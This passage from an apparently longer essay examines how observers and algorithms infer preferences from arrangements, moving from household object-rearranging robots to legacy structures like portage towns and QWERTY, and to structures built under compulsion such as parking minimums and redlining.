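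The system, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to extract rules from each of the five arrangements and merge them into one list. The list can give an object more than one acceptable place. ContextSortLM put 59% of objects in the right place, compared with 53% for a method that summarised the five arrangements in a paragraph and 44% for one that used a single arrangement chosen at random. All three used the same version of GPT-4, so the differences probably come from how much of the person's history each method used and how well it recorded exceptions. A method given only the partly filled shelf reached 31% in unfamiliar kinds of furniture, but it did not use a large language model.

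An object in the "wrong" place may still suit the person. Someone with two identical shelves may want the mugs together but not care which shelf they are on. The researchers therefore asked 108 other people to look at a person's five arrangements and judge whether each system's result matched that person's preferences. For identical shelves, they accepted the paragraph method's results slightly more often than ContextSortLM's. For furniture with several kinds of surface, they accepted ContextSortLM's results 61% of the time and the paragraph method's 7%. When they ranked the results, few of the differences between systems were statistically significant, which suggests that people tolerate a fair amount of variation.

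The raters were strangers too, and some wrote that the person's preferences were unclear. Ramachandruni and Chernova did not ask the original 72 people about the results, so nobody knows how many of the misplaced objects, 41% of the total, would have annoyed them.

### Objects the robot should leave alone

These tests assume that every object belongs somewhere on the furniture in front of the robot. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) drops that assumption by adding "unplaced" to the possible places. A robot tidying a bathroom can then learn that a particular person doesn't want the stapler on any shelf.

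Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model from scratch on one person's past arrangements of one room. The model gives each place a probability, and if the top two are nearly tied, a language model decides instead. On the 72 workers' arrangements, APOLLO got 61% right, against 59% for ContextSortLM, and used the language model for only 23% of objects. The small model alone also reached 59%, so most of what this test requires can be learned from five examples without general knowledge of homes.

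To test when a robot should leave things alone, the researchers created a second dataset, APOR, with 30 simulated residents. A language model played ten characters, such as one who displays as much as possible and one who keeps everything low and within reach, and arranged their rooms. The table gives the proportion of correct decisions. The last row is calculated from the published share of unplaced objects for each character.

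| Method | All objects | Objects with a place in the room | Objects to leave unplaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Leaving everything unplaced | about 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that never moved anything would have beaten ContextSortLM overall. ContextSortLM was the best at finding the right place for objects that had one, but it was poor at recognising objects that should be left unplaced. APOLLO would have beaten the do-nothing robot by a modest margin. For the character who wants very few things on show, about 72% of decisions were "unplaced", so doing nothing would have scored nearly as well as APOLLO's 77%.

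APOLLO learns to leave an object alone when the resident doesn't want it in the room, but not when it is uncertain where the object belongs. When its small model is uncertain, it consults a language model that was trained on a great deal of text about homes but whose only information about this resident is the same few arrangements. If the uncertainty arises because the resident is unusual, knowledge of typical homes may make the answer worse. The robot could instead leave an object, such as a stapler, on the table and wait to see where somebody puts it.

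### Four reasons for an arrangement

None of these systems represents why a person puts things where they do. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) propose four reasons. Someone may put an object in a particular place because it fits the space well (practicality), because they use it often and can reach it easily there (habit), because it belongs with related things (coherence), or because most people would expect to find it there (convention).

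They had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The ratings mostly fell into four groups that matched the four reasons. People considered practicality and habit most important. They were also more satisfied with arrangements they rated highly for practicality, habit or coherence, but the link between satisfaction and convention was too weak to be sure of.

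People arranged the same objects very differently. The researchers measured the similarity of two arrangements by dividing the number of shared placements by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27, which means two people agreed on about four of every ten objects. Agreement was higher in the kitchen, at about five in ten, so a robot that copied a randomly chosen person's kitchen would misplace about half of the objects by another person's standards.

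A planning program then tried to reproduce individual arrangements by maximising a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × practicality + w₂ × habit + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × convention

The program put between 40% and 90% of objects where the person had put them, and did better in kitchens than in living rooms. For two people, it left a sofa cushion in a decorative bowl. The researchers demonstrated it on four selected participants with ten objects each and did not run it with average weights for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the personal weights helped. The program also took the weights from the questionnaire rather than inferring them from the room.

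Inferring how much weight people give each reason for a placement would be difficult because one placement can serve several reasons. Fashae and colleagues give the example of mugs stored near the kettle, which is convenient for someone who makes tea every day and also a sensible use of the space. In their data, one of the three statements about habit was closely associated with practicality. If both reasons lead people to put mugs in the same spot, seeing the mugs there doesn't show which reason they weight heavily.

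### From a screen to a lived-in kitchen

Arranging pictures of objects on a screen leaves out much of what shapes a real kitchen, such as having to reach the top shelf afterwards or being too tired to put a pan away. The participants also had to place objects they might not own. One person in the study by Fashae and colleagues put several items on the coffee table because they would not have kept them in a living room at all. A system that learned from this arrangement would wrongly infer that the person likes those items there.

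Experimental arrangements are in one way better evidence than real ones, because each is someone's finished attempt to show what they wanted. A real kitchen at any given moment is partly arranged and partly in use. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that one stray object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, can cause ContextSortLM to treat the fridge as a place for mugs. Collin and Ayub deliberately misplaced two of ten visible objects in some of their synthetic rooms and found only small effects, with ContextSortLM's accuracy falling from 24.3% to 22.9%. But they scattered those errors among the synthetic residents' orderly arrangements. Real mess is probably less random, and if everyone in a household drops the post on the same chair, the chair will look like the place for post.

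Most homes also have more than one resident, but the datasets credit each arrangement to a single person. Suppose one partner always returns the mugs to the cupboard and the other always leaves them by the kettle, so a robot sees them in each place about half the time. ContextSortLM allows for several acceptable places, so it would probably infer that the household is flexible about mugs, even though each partner has a firm preference. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several residents to future work. To detect the disagreement, a robot would need to know who moved the mugs. It would then have to decide whose preference to follow, which becomes harder when the residents have unequal say over the space.

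### The mug beside the kettle

A robot enters a kitchen and sees one mug on the counter beside the kettle, below a closed cupboard that holds the other mugs. The mug's location has at least four plausible explanations. Someone may make tea every morning and want the mug there. The cupboard may have been full when someone put the mugs away. A guest may have washed up without knowing where the mug goes. Or the mug may belong to a child who can't reach the cupboard.

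All four explain the scene about equally well, so the robot needs to observe something that they predict differently.

| Explanations | Further observation | What each one predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habit or full cupboard | Where the mug goes once the cupboard has room | Habit: back by the kettle. Full cupboard: in with the other mugs. |
| Habit or guest | Where the mug goes after the next wash, with no guest in the house | Habit: back by the kettle. Guest: into the cupboard. |
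| Habit or child | Where the mug goes while the child is away for a week | Habit: back by the kettle. Child: into the cupboard. |
| Full cupboard or guest | Whether the cupboard has a gap now, if nobody has touched it since | Full cupboard: no gap. Guest: a gap the size of a mug. |
| Full cupboard or child | Which mug is on the counter on other days | Full cupboard: whichever one was left over. Child: always the same one. |
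| Guest or child | What else is out of its usual place | Guest: other clean dishes from the same meal. Child: nothing else, but cereal and plastic cups are on low shelves. |

Opening the cupboard takes a few seconds, but most of the other observations take days. They require a record like the sample log in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which lists when each object in a home was moved. In the log, a cup goes from the cupboard to the table at 18:10 and back at 18:50. A robot that saw the room only at 18:30 might infer that the cup belongs on the table, but the log shows that somebody was having tea.

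Repetition helps distinguish between only some of these pairs of explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mug goes back beside the kettle after 80% of washes if this is someone's habit, and after 10% if a guest left it there once. If it goes back three times in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of habit is 0.8³/0.1³, or 512. But if the cupboard stays full, the mug will end up by the kettle just as often without any habit, so the likelihood ratio between habit and a full cupboard is 1, however many washes are observed.

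To infer where a household wants a mug, the robot should count the times somebody puts it back in the same place rather than the days it has been there. If a guest leaves a mug on a shelf and nobody touches it for a week, its position still reflects only one decision.

The robot could also create the missing evidence by making room in the cupboard and seeing where someone puts the next clean mug, though for a mug it would be easier to ask. Biologists used a similar method when they cut down trees to see how termites would change their mounds.

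### When one question is better

A robot can sometimes decide where to put a mug it has just washed without knowing why the mug was on the counter before. If the cupboard is full, the mug has to go back on the counter for now, whatever the reason. If the cupboard has room, the mug should go by the kettle under the explanations of habit and the child's reach, and in the cupboard under the other two, so the robot only needs to know which of these two places is right.

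Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, turn this into a rule for when to stop asking. Their robot watches two demonstrations of someone filling a fridge, and a language model writes five possible preferences that would explain them. For each plan, the robot calculates how much worse it expects that plan to be than the best one available:

expected loss = Σ P(preference) × (best possible score − this plan's score)

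The sum covers all candidate preferences. The robot stops asking when some plan has an expected loss of 0.07 or less, on a scale where 1 means every object is in the wrong place.

For the mug, suppose the cupboard now has room and the robot assigns a probability of 40% to habit, 30% to the full cupboard, 20% to the child and 10% to the guest. The expected loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for returning the mug to the kettle and 0.6 for putting it in the cupboard. Both are far above 0.07, so the robot should ask.

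The robot should also ask the question that it expects will reduce its uncertainty the most, as APRICOT does. "Do you want this mug by the kettle?" has a 60% chance of a yes, so an honest answer gives 0.97 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. "Did a guest leave this here?" would probably get a no, and gives only 0.47 bits. The answer to the first question tells the robot where to put the mug, even if the robot remains unsure whether the mug is there for the child.

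In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT identified a correct preference 58% of the time after an average of 2.15 questions, compared with 35% for a system that asked nothing. Two other systems, which let a language model decide what to ask and when to stop, asked more questions (about eight and four on average) but were right only 39% and 43% of the time. A language model with a fixed preference also answered the questions, so the test did not measure whether people would tire of them. APRICOT assumes that one of its candidate preferences is equivalent to the true one, so if none of them accounts for a child in the household, its questions may not reveal that one lives there.

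Sometimes the resident can tell the robot what they want. Kapelyukh and Johns's network has to infer left-handedness from how someone arranges a desk, but *GOPLA* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence such as "I am left-handed, help me place the pen". It found a suitable place without collisions in 70% of tests on real scenes, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. *Set It Up* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses people's written descriptions of how they want a kind of table or bookshelf laid out, along with five examples. These systems don't have to infer the preference, but the resident has to think of it and put it into words.

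Abdo and colleagues considered it impractical for a robot to keep asking people about their preferences, which seems right for most kitchen objects. A household would not put up with questions about each of its hundreds of objects, and the raters in Ramachandruni and Chernova's study accepted most small variations anyway. But Abdo and colleagues also cite research in which people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal belongings, which suggests that a robot should ask before moving those.

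A robot should ask when the possible explanations call for different actions and further observation won't soon show which is right, as with a mug left below a cupboard that is nearly always full. It should also ask when a mistake could be serious. Painkillers may be on a low shelf because someone can't reach higher or because a guest put them there, and a robot in a home with a toddler should not wait through several more doses to find out. If two residents disagree about where the mug belongs, though, asking whoever is in the kitchen will get only that person's answer.

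## Towns at old portage sites and the QWERTY keyboard: structures that outlive their purpose

A mug takes seconds to move, so if it stays beside the kettle for months, the household probably doesn't mind having it there. A city is much harder to move. Richmond, Virginia, grew at the falls of the James River because ships could go no further, and it is still there more than a century after river traders stopped needing the site. Richmond is a *legacy structure*, one that remains after the reason for building it has gone.

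Economists use the term *path dependence* when a present arrangement depends on early events as well as on what people want now. *Lock-in* occurs when people would choose a different arrangement if they were starting again, but the expense or effort of changing keeps them in the current one. An observer inferring preferences from a city or a keyboard has to work out whether people still want it or are only avoiding the expense or effort of replacing it.

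### Towns where boats had to stop

A *portage* is a place where travellers had to carry a boat or its cargo over land, for example around rapids. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied what happened to such places in the United States. Many are on the fall line, a geological boundary that runs from New Jersey to Texas and usually marks a river's last rapids before the sea. Inland planters sent tobacco downriver to Richmond in slow, canoe-like boats, and ocean-going ships came upriver to meet them. Merchants settled there, and financial services followed. Canals and railways then made the stop unnecessary. The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% by 1930.

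To test whether people live in these places just because they like rivers, Bleakley and Lin compared portage sites with other places in the same river basins, across 53 rivers. They counted every point where one of these rivers crosses the fall line as a portage site, even if they could not confirm that anyone had traded there. Using only sites with a recorded history might have left out the ones that failed.

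In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a portage site had about three times the population density of comparable tracts. For counties, it was about 2.5 times. Where the river drained 10% more land upstream, population density at the portage was about 4% higher. More land upstream would once have meant more farmers with crops to ship.

Old buildings do not explain why towns persisted at portage sites. In 1990, fewer than 15% of the houses in portage counties were more than 50 years old, compared with 20% in the other counties studied. The density advantage of portage sites over other places also grew after portage ended, with the ratio about 1.6 times as high in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870.

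If leftover railways or housing were keeping people at old portage sites, portage cities should have more of these than equally dense cities elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin found no clear difference, although they can't rule out the effect of some asset they didn't measure. They conclude that early trade determined where people gathered, and that others kept coming because people were already there. After the railway arrived, coal from the interior went past Richmond to the seaport, but growers still brought their tobacco to Richmond because the tobacco merchants were there.

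Bleakley and Lin doubt that moving Richmond up or down the James would make its residents much better off. Its exact location seems arbitrary rather than bad. The residents have good reasons to want a city, but its position at the falls is very weak evidence that they want to live beside rapids.

### A fresh choice of sites

It is hard to find out whether people would choose an old location again, because existing towns influence every later choice. A family that moves to Richmond is choosing a place that already has jobs and schools. To learn whether people would put a city there, an observer would have to remove all the towns and see where they built new ones.

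Even severe disasters rarely provide this evidence. Japanese cities quickly returned to their earlier population trends after the bombing of the Second World War, but people could still use the old city as a meeting point, and a national government could help rebuild it. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2013; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2018) finds a more complete break in Roman Britain. The last legions left around AD 410, the economy collapsed, and Britain had no functioning towns between about 450 and 600, whereas many Roman towns in France shrank but survived.

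Roman towns had depended heavily on roads, which the army used. In the Middle Ages, better boats made access to water more important. Michaels and Rauch considered three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prediction for Britain | Prediction for France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same sites were always best | Towns return to Roman sites | Towns stay at Roman sites |
| The best sites changed, and towns follow the best sites | Towns move | Towns move |
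| The best sites changed, but an existing town holds people in place | Towns move | Towns stay at Roman sites |

The results fit the last row. Michaels and Rauch measured how much more likely a later town was to stand near a Roman town than elsewhere. From the early Middle Ages to about 1700, this ratio was roughly three times as high in France as in Britain. Today, 16 of France's 20 largest cities are near Roman towns, compared with three of Britain's 20 largest.

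Britain's new sites were also better for trade by water. Its medieval towns were about two and a half times as likely as its Roman ones to be near the coast or a navigable river leading to it, while the proportion in France barely changed. In 1700, 42% of the French urban population still lived without such access, compared with 13% in Britain. This probably held French towns back, because towns with such access grew faster in both countries.

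The British evidence applies to France only if the two countries were otherwise similar. Michaels and Rauch found that town sites were about equally stable in both countries before the Roman period and again after the Middle Ages, which makes it less likely that the British were just more willing to move. They also found that French towns with a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive than those without one, which survived at about the British rate. Some historians think that bishops kept towns going by providing local services. If so, a French town's survival is evidence that it had a bishop, but little evidence that its site was good.

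The reset was incomplete because Roman roads and masonry survived in Britain and drew some people back to the old sites. It is also evidence only of what medieval people wanted, and someone choosing a site for a city today might care less about access by boat.

### Why typists still use QWERTY

In the late 1860s, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes developed a typewriter in which each key swung a metal bar up to the paper. Neighbouring bars jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys. Remington's mechanics had nearly finished the QWERTY layout by 1873. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that it solved the jamming problem very well. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, letters with neighbouring bars appear one after the other only 146 times under QWERTY. On the same machine, the Dvorak layout from the 1930s would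 have produced 2,358 such pairs.

David (1985) argues in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that better machines had largely removed this reason for QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as the American industry was adopting it as a standard. He gives three causes of lock-in: a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and typists could not easily recover the time spent learning one. Touch typing, or typing from memory, had begun in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Businesses bought machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the layout typists knew.

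David concludes that competition led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". This conclusion requires evidence that another layout was better. He mentions that Dvorak users held most of the world's speed-typing records, but people who enter contests are not typical typists. His main evidence is a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which indicated that the extra speed from Dvorak would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

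In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence for Dvorak's superiority. They criticised the Navy's comparison of typists retrained on Dvorak with others who practised on QWERTY, because the two groups were not comparable and the Navy measured their progress differently. It compared the first and last days of training for Dvorak, but the averages of the first four days and the last four for QWERTY. If everyone improved by one word per minute each day for 20 days, the Dvorak method would record a gain of 19 words per minute and the QWERTY method a gain of 16.

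The Navy study had other weaknesses. Only fourteen typists were selected for retraining, according to MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*. Galbraith and Kay say that August Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted the study and wrote the report. He also stood to earn money from his patent.

Critics of Dvorak cite a 1956 test of 20 typists that Earl Strong ran for the US government. Strong retrained one group on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took about 100 hours according to *Dvorak keyboard layout*. He then gave that group and an equally able QWERTY group further training. Dvorak showed no advantage, and its users made more errors. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of distorting the facts and omitting relevant information about Strong.

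The Navy study deserves little weight, and Strong's test was too small to rule out a difference of a few per cent. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. QWERTY is probably not much worse than Dvorak, and may be about as good. QWERTY could have survived either way, so its survival does not help settle the dispute.

### What survival reveals

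Suppose that replacing a structure costs C, and that the best alternative is better by D over the whole time people would use it. People who know both figures replace the structure if D is greater than C and keep it if D is less. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the same rule for technologies. An observer who sees that a structure has survived can therefore infer only that

D < C

Suppose C is 100. If D is 60, people keep something they would not choose again. If D is −60, they keep something better than every alternative. The structure survives in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

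A structure's survival is more informative when it is easy to replace. If it survives when C is 5, no alternative can be better by more than 5, so people must be keeping something close to what they would choose. Replacement is more informative when C is high, because someone who replaces a structure when C is 100 must expect the new one to be at least 100 better.

For a typist, C is mostly the time spent relearning. Suppose this is 100 hours and Dvorak is 5% faster. The same text then takes 1/1.05 of the time, or about 4.8% less, so the typist recovers the 100 hours after about 2,100 hours of typing. That is nearly six years at an hour a day, but only about a year for a full-time typist. If Dvorak were 20% faster, the lowest figure in an Apple advertisement that David quotes, 600 hours would be enough.

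That few full-time typists switched to Dvorak doesn't necessarily show that its advantage was small, because whoever pays for retraining may not be the one who benefits. Galbraith and Kay point out that typists gained little in the job market by typing much faster than their certificate required. Employers would have gained from the extra speed, but David notes that they had little reason to pay for a skill that staff could take to another firm.

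People may also be stuck with an arrangement that none of them can change alone. In Michaels and Rauch's model, a person's output depends on the quality of the site and on whether a town is there. Suppose a better site adds 2 and being in a town adds 5. Residents of a town on the worse site get 5 each. Anyone who moved to the better site alone would get 2, but if they all moved together, each would get 7. Nobody moves, even though moving costs nothing in this example. The town's survival shows that no resident would gain by leaving alone, but all of them would prefer the town to be on the better site.

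### What upkeep adds

Most structures decay unless someone looks after them. If people freely pay *m* a year for upkeep and could walk away at no cost, they must value the structure at *m* a year or more. Someone who paid 10 a year to maintain a shed worth 7 a year to them could gain 3 a year by letting it fall down.

If walking away from the structure would cost the equivalent of *k* a year, upkeep of *m* a year shows only that the structure is worth at least *m* − *k* a year. For example, an owner might spend 10 a year repairing a garden wall because its collapse would lead to claims from neighbours worth 8 a year. The repairs then show only that the wall itself is worth at least 2 a year. Rules that forbid replacement have a similar effect, as the next section describes.

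Upkeep also can't show that people prefer a structure to the best alternative, only that they prefer it to having nothing. An office that replaces its worn-out QWERTY keyboards clearly wants keyboards, but it might have preferred a different layout if its staff had learned one.

People in Britain and France dug and maintained canals at great expense, which Michaels and Rauch take as evidence that they valued water transport. In an inland town, a canal is also evidence of a disadvantage of the site, because people were paying to make up for its poor access to water transport. It would be a mistake to infer from this spending that they liked their inland location.

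### What an algorithm would conclude

An algorithm that assumes every structure is a recent and deliberate choice in effect sets C to zero, and would infer that nothing better was available. This is a separate mistake from assuming the wrong planning horizon, because an algorithm given Richmond's exact age could still ignore the cost of moving the city.

| What the algorithm observes | What it would infer | Data that would correct it | A better inference |
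| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A city beside rapids | People want to live near rapids | The date of the first settlement, employment in water transport, and where new houses go | People want to live near jobs and other people |
| A medieval French town far from navigable water | Its people had little use for boats | The town's Roman origin, canal repair records, and the sites of new towns in Britain | They wanted water transport, but not enough to leave an existing town |
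| A QWERTY keyboard | Typists like this order of letters | The age of the layout, the time needed to relearn, and what beginners choose | Typists want to use the skill they already have |

The algorithm would need to distinguish when people chose a town's site from when they built its current houses. Most of the houses around Richmond are fairly new, so an algorithm given only their ages might infer that people had recently picked the site for its rapids. Replacement rates could mislead it in a similar way. People replace keyboards often, and an algorithm that counted each purchase as a new choice of layout would keep raising its estimate of the probability that typists like QWERTY. But a typist's skill is harder to replace than a keyboard and lasts much longer. Many computers now let people change the layout in software, so they can switch without buying new equipment, but they still have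 to relearn how to type.

New construction is better evidence of current goals, because someone starting from nothing has no old structure to replace. Even so, a beginner has a reason to learn the layout that other people's keyboards use, and a builder has a reason to put houses near jobs. Old cities can also affect where new ones form. *Identifying Agglomeration Shadows* (Hornbeck, Michaels and Rauch, 2025) finds that ancient Mediterranean ports discouraged dense urban development at intermediate distances and encouraged new cities further away. A stretch of coast may therefore be empty because it is too close to an old port, even if it is otherwise a good site for a city.

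RLSP, the algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from her room, could account for replacement costs if its model of the world included them. A simulated person would then leave an expensive structure standing whether or not they liked it, so RLSP would give the structure a weight close to zero, as it did for the vase that Alice never passed. But its model has only one person, so to explain a town that everyone would like to move, RLSP would also have to represent how each resident's choice depends on what the others do.

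### When the structure has changed what people want

The calculation above treats D as fixed, but living with a structure can change how much people like it. In David's account, manufacturers adapted their typewriters to typists' habits, and those habits had come from earlier typewriters. After years of practice, a typist may dislike every other layout. Suppose someone could transfer all of the typist's skill to Dvorak overnight, for free. A typist who would accept has only been avoiding the work of relearning, while one who would still refuse has come to prefer QWERTY for itself.

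Typists' preference for QWERTY is real, but it is poor evidence that the layout was a good choice. If people become attached to whichever layout they learn, Dvorak users would be just as loyal to Dvorak, and an observer could not tell from typists' contentment with QWERTY which layout was better. The spread of genes for digesting milk among dairy farmers raised the same difficulty, because those people had also changed to fit their surroundings.

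An observer could learn more from people who have used both layouts for a long time, or from beginners who have used neither. However, most people who know both layouts chose to learn the second one, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied with the first. Beginners aren't attached to either layout yet, but they don't know what either is like after years of use.

A person's preferences can also change over time. A typist might not want to switch from QWERTY today, but might be glad of it a year after switching. The keyboard on the typist's desk is evidence only of the present preference. Asking the typist has the same limitation, because the typist would be answering before that change.

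Which preference should count depends on who will live with the decision. A household robot should leave its owner's keyboard alone, even if the owner would have been happier with Dvorak from the start. A school choosing a layout to teach has less reason to consider how attached existing typists are to QWERTY, although it should consider which keyboards its pupils will use later. When planners choose a site for a new city, most of the people affected do not live there yet. Michaels and Rauch warn that such planners may trap people in a bad location for centuries. Later residents may well grow fond of any site, so their approval would not show that the planners had chosen well. Flood damage and transport costs would be a better check, since they depend much less on what residents are used to.

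## Parking lots, segregated neighbourhoods and worn paths: structures built under compulsion

Until 2012, anyone who built flats in most parts of Seattle had to provide at least one parking space per flat, even if the tenants had no cars. An observer who later counted the spaces might conclude that every household had wanted one. The builders could leave out the parking only if the city exempted them, whereas a typist can switch from QWERTY by taking the time to learn another layout.

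American Scientist's *Building in Our Value(s)* (2026) describes the urban environment as the product of a long history of choices that express values. That seems right, but a council, a lender or a highway official may have made those choices, and the people who live with the result may have had no say. Jeon and colleagues' model treats an observed state as a choice, so an observer who applies it here will go wrong if they include options that these people never had.

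### What a parking minimum hides

A *minimum parking requirement* is a zoning rule that requires a new building to have a certain number of off-street parking spaces. American cities began adopting these rules in the late 1920s to relieve crowded kerbs. UCLA Center for Parking Policy's *The Impacts of Minimum Parking Requirements* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of cities with these rules rose from 17% in 1946 to 70% in 1951.

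Cities often copied their parking requirements from one another or from a professional manual. Half of the manual's parking rates were each based on four or fewer studies. It gave restaurants a rate of 9.95 spaces per 1,000 square feet, although the counts behind that figure ranged from 3.55 to 15.92 parked cars. San Jose required 25 spaces per 1,000 square feet of dining area until it abolished its minimums in 2022, so a restaurant's car park had to be about eight times as large as its dining room. The size of such a car park is very weak evidence of how many diners wanted to drive there.

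Under a minimum, the number of spaces in a building follows a simple rule:

spaces built = max(minimum, number the developer would choose)

Suppose a rule requires at least 40 parking spaces. A developer who builds 50 presumably wanted 50, but one who builds 40 might have wanted 40, 15 or none. Planners call the minimum *binding* if it makes the developer build more than they would have chosen. After the rule is repealed, the number of spaces a developer builds is the number they chose.

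### What developers built in Seattle and Buffalo

In 2012, Seattle abolished its parking minimums in dense centres and near frequent public transport, and halved them along some other transport routes. Buffalo, New York, abolished its minimums citywide in 2017. Researchers then compared the parking built with new buildings to what the old rules would have required.

| | Seattle | Buffalo |
| --- | --- | --- |
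| Sample | 868 developments approved between June 2012 and October 2017 | 36 major developments from the two years after repeal |
| Parking built, compared with the old requirement | 40% less in the areas with relaxed rules | 21% less |
| Developments that still included parking | 70% of those in areas with no minimum | 83% |

Gabbe, Pierce and Clowers (2020) calculate in *How Developers Respond to Parking Reform* that developers in Seattle built almost 18,000 fewer spaces across 26,300 homes. Where the city required no parking, the average building had 0.49 spaces per home, about half the old minimum. Where the city still required one space per home, more than two-thirds of developments had exactly one. It is unlikely that so many developers wanted exactly that number, so many of them probably built it because of the rule.

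Buffalo's average combines opposite responses. Mixed-use projects, which combine homes with shops or offices, had 53% less parking than the old rules required. Purely residential and purely commercial projects continued to exceed the old minimums, and the four commercial ones had 64% more parking than the rules had required. An observer who attributed all of Buffalo's parking to compulsion would have been wrong about the developers of these single-use projects.

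*What Happens When Cities Eliminate Minimum Parking Requirements?* (Schwartz, 2026) reviews 12 places and finds that developers built less parking than the old minimum in nine and more in three. In central Washington, D.C., they built 139% more, because the old minimum was very low.

Repeal helps separate what developers wanted from what the city required, but imperfectly. The researchers compared new buildings with the old rules rather than with what developers would have built under those rules, and some developers had always obtained exemptions. Gould (2023) reports in *Parking Reform Legalized Most of the New Homes in Buffalo and Seattle* that Buffalo approved one in three new homes through exemptions in the six months before its repeal. Gould, who works for a think tank and helps cities reduce their parking rules, also reports that 60 to 70% of new homes in the two cities would have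 been illegal before the reforms. Two Seattle planners warned her that nobody can attribute a change in the housing market to one change in the rules. Their warning applies more to the number of homes built than to the amount of parking per home.

### Whose wants repeal reveals

Developers build what they expect to be profitable, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what tenants want. Lenders and national chains also influence what they build. In Atlanta, lenders would not finance commercial buildings without parking, and chains often have their own parking minimums. Even after a city repeals its minimums, tenants may still have no choice if the rent includes a space. More than 70% of American renter households without a car have a parking space.

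Neighbours' preferences are harder to infer from buildings. KIRO 7's *Tacoma considers scrapping parking mandates for new developments* (2026) reports that when Tacoma, Washington, considered ending its parking minimums in December 2026, residents objected that cars would spill onto their streets. A developer who leaves out parking doesn't have to deal with the crowded kerb, so new buildings give almost no evidence of what these residents want. The old rules did give some, because neighbours who wanted room at the kerb had reason to support them. A structure built under compulsion can therefore be good evidence of a preference, but the preference may belong to the people who made or supported the rule.

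Politicians have to weigh these groups against each other. Boston's city council voted 8–4 in November 2026 to end the city's parking minimums, a change that still needed the zoning commission's approval. With that approval, Boston would join the hundreds of municipalities that no longer require parking with new homes, according to MilNeil (2026) in *Boston City Council Votes to End Expensive Off-Street Parking Mandates*. Dorchester Reporter's *City council votes 8-4 to eliminate off-street parking requirement for new housing* (2026) lists property and environmental groups among the supporters. Councillor Erin Murphy, who voted against the change, asked how a family of five could bring home a week's groceries on a bicycle.

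Parking also affects whether people want a car. San Francisco allocates some affordable flats by lottery, and winners usually accept whichever flat they are offered. In buildings without parking, 38% of households owned a car, compared with more than 81% in buildings with at least one space per flat. The UCLA Center for Parking Policy considers this especially strong evidence that parking increases car ownership, because the winners had little choice of building. After cities repeal parking requirements, developers are therefore responding to demand that decades of required parking helped create.

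### Covenants, zoning and lending maps

In large American cities in 1950, Black and white households mostly lived in separate neighbourhoods. Many Black families had no other option, so an observer could be wrong to infer from a map that both groups wanted to live apart. One reason was the *racial covenant*, a clause in a property deed that forbade the owner to sell or rent to Black people, and often to members of other groups. Courts enforced these clauses until 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that they could not. Congress banned most housing discrimination in 1968.

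Zoning worked less openly. The Supreme Court had struck down explicitly racial zoning in 1917, but a suburb could still allow only detached houses on large plots. This kept out people who couldn't afford such a house, including a disproportionate number of Black families.

Federal agencies also influenced who could borrow. In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which refinanced mortgages for struggling owners, drew maps grading neighbourhoods by lending risk from A to D. The maps showed D areas in red, and "redlining" came to mean refusing credit to a whole neighbourhood. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured lenders against losses, so it was harder to get a mortgage where the agency refused to insure one.

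Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, estimate how much the maps changed neighbourhoods. They could not simply compare the two sides of a red line, because the mapmakers often drew lines where neighbourhoods already differed. One solution, which Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues describe in *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, is to find comparison boundaries that had similar differences beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap in home ownership grew from 10 to 18 percentage points across the real lines, and from 10 to 13 across the comparison boundaries. The estimated effect of the maps would be 8 minus 3, or 5 percentage points.

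The study finds that the maps reduced home ownership, house values and rents in later decades, and increased segregation. A separate comparison of cities just above and below the population cutoff for HOLC maps gave broadly similar results. *Long Term Effects of the 1930s HOLC Redlining Maps* roughly estimates that redlining could account for 40 to 50% of the gap in house values across a boundary.

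In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2022), Fishback, Rose and colleagues conclude that HOLC's maps had little effect on where HOLC or the FHA operated. They find that, from the start, the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived, and that this changed little after HOLC drew its maps. HOLC lent widely in these neighbourhoods, including to Black homeowners.

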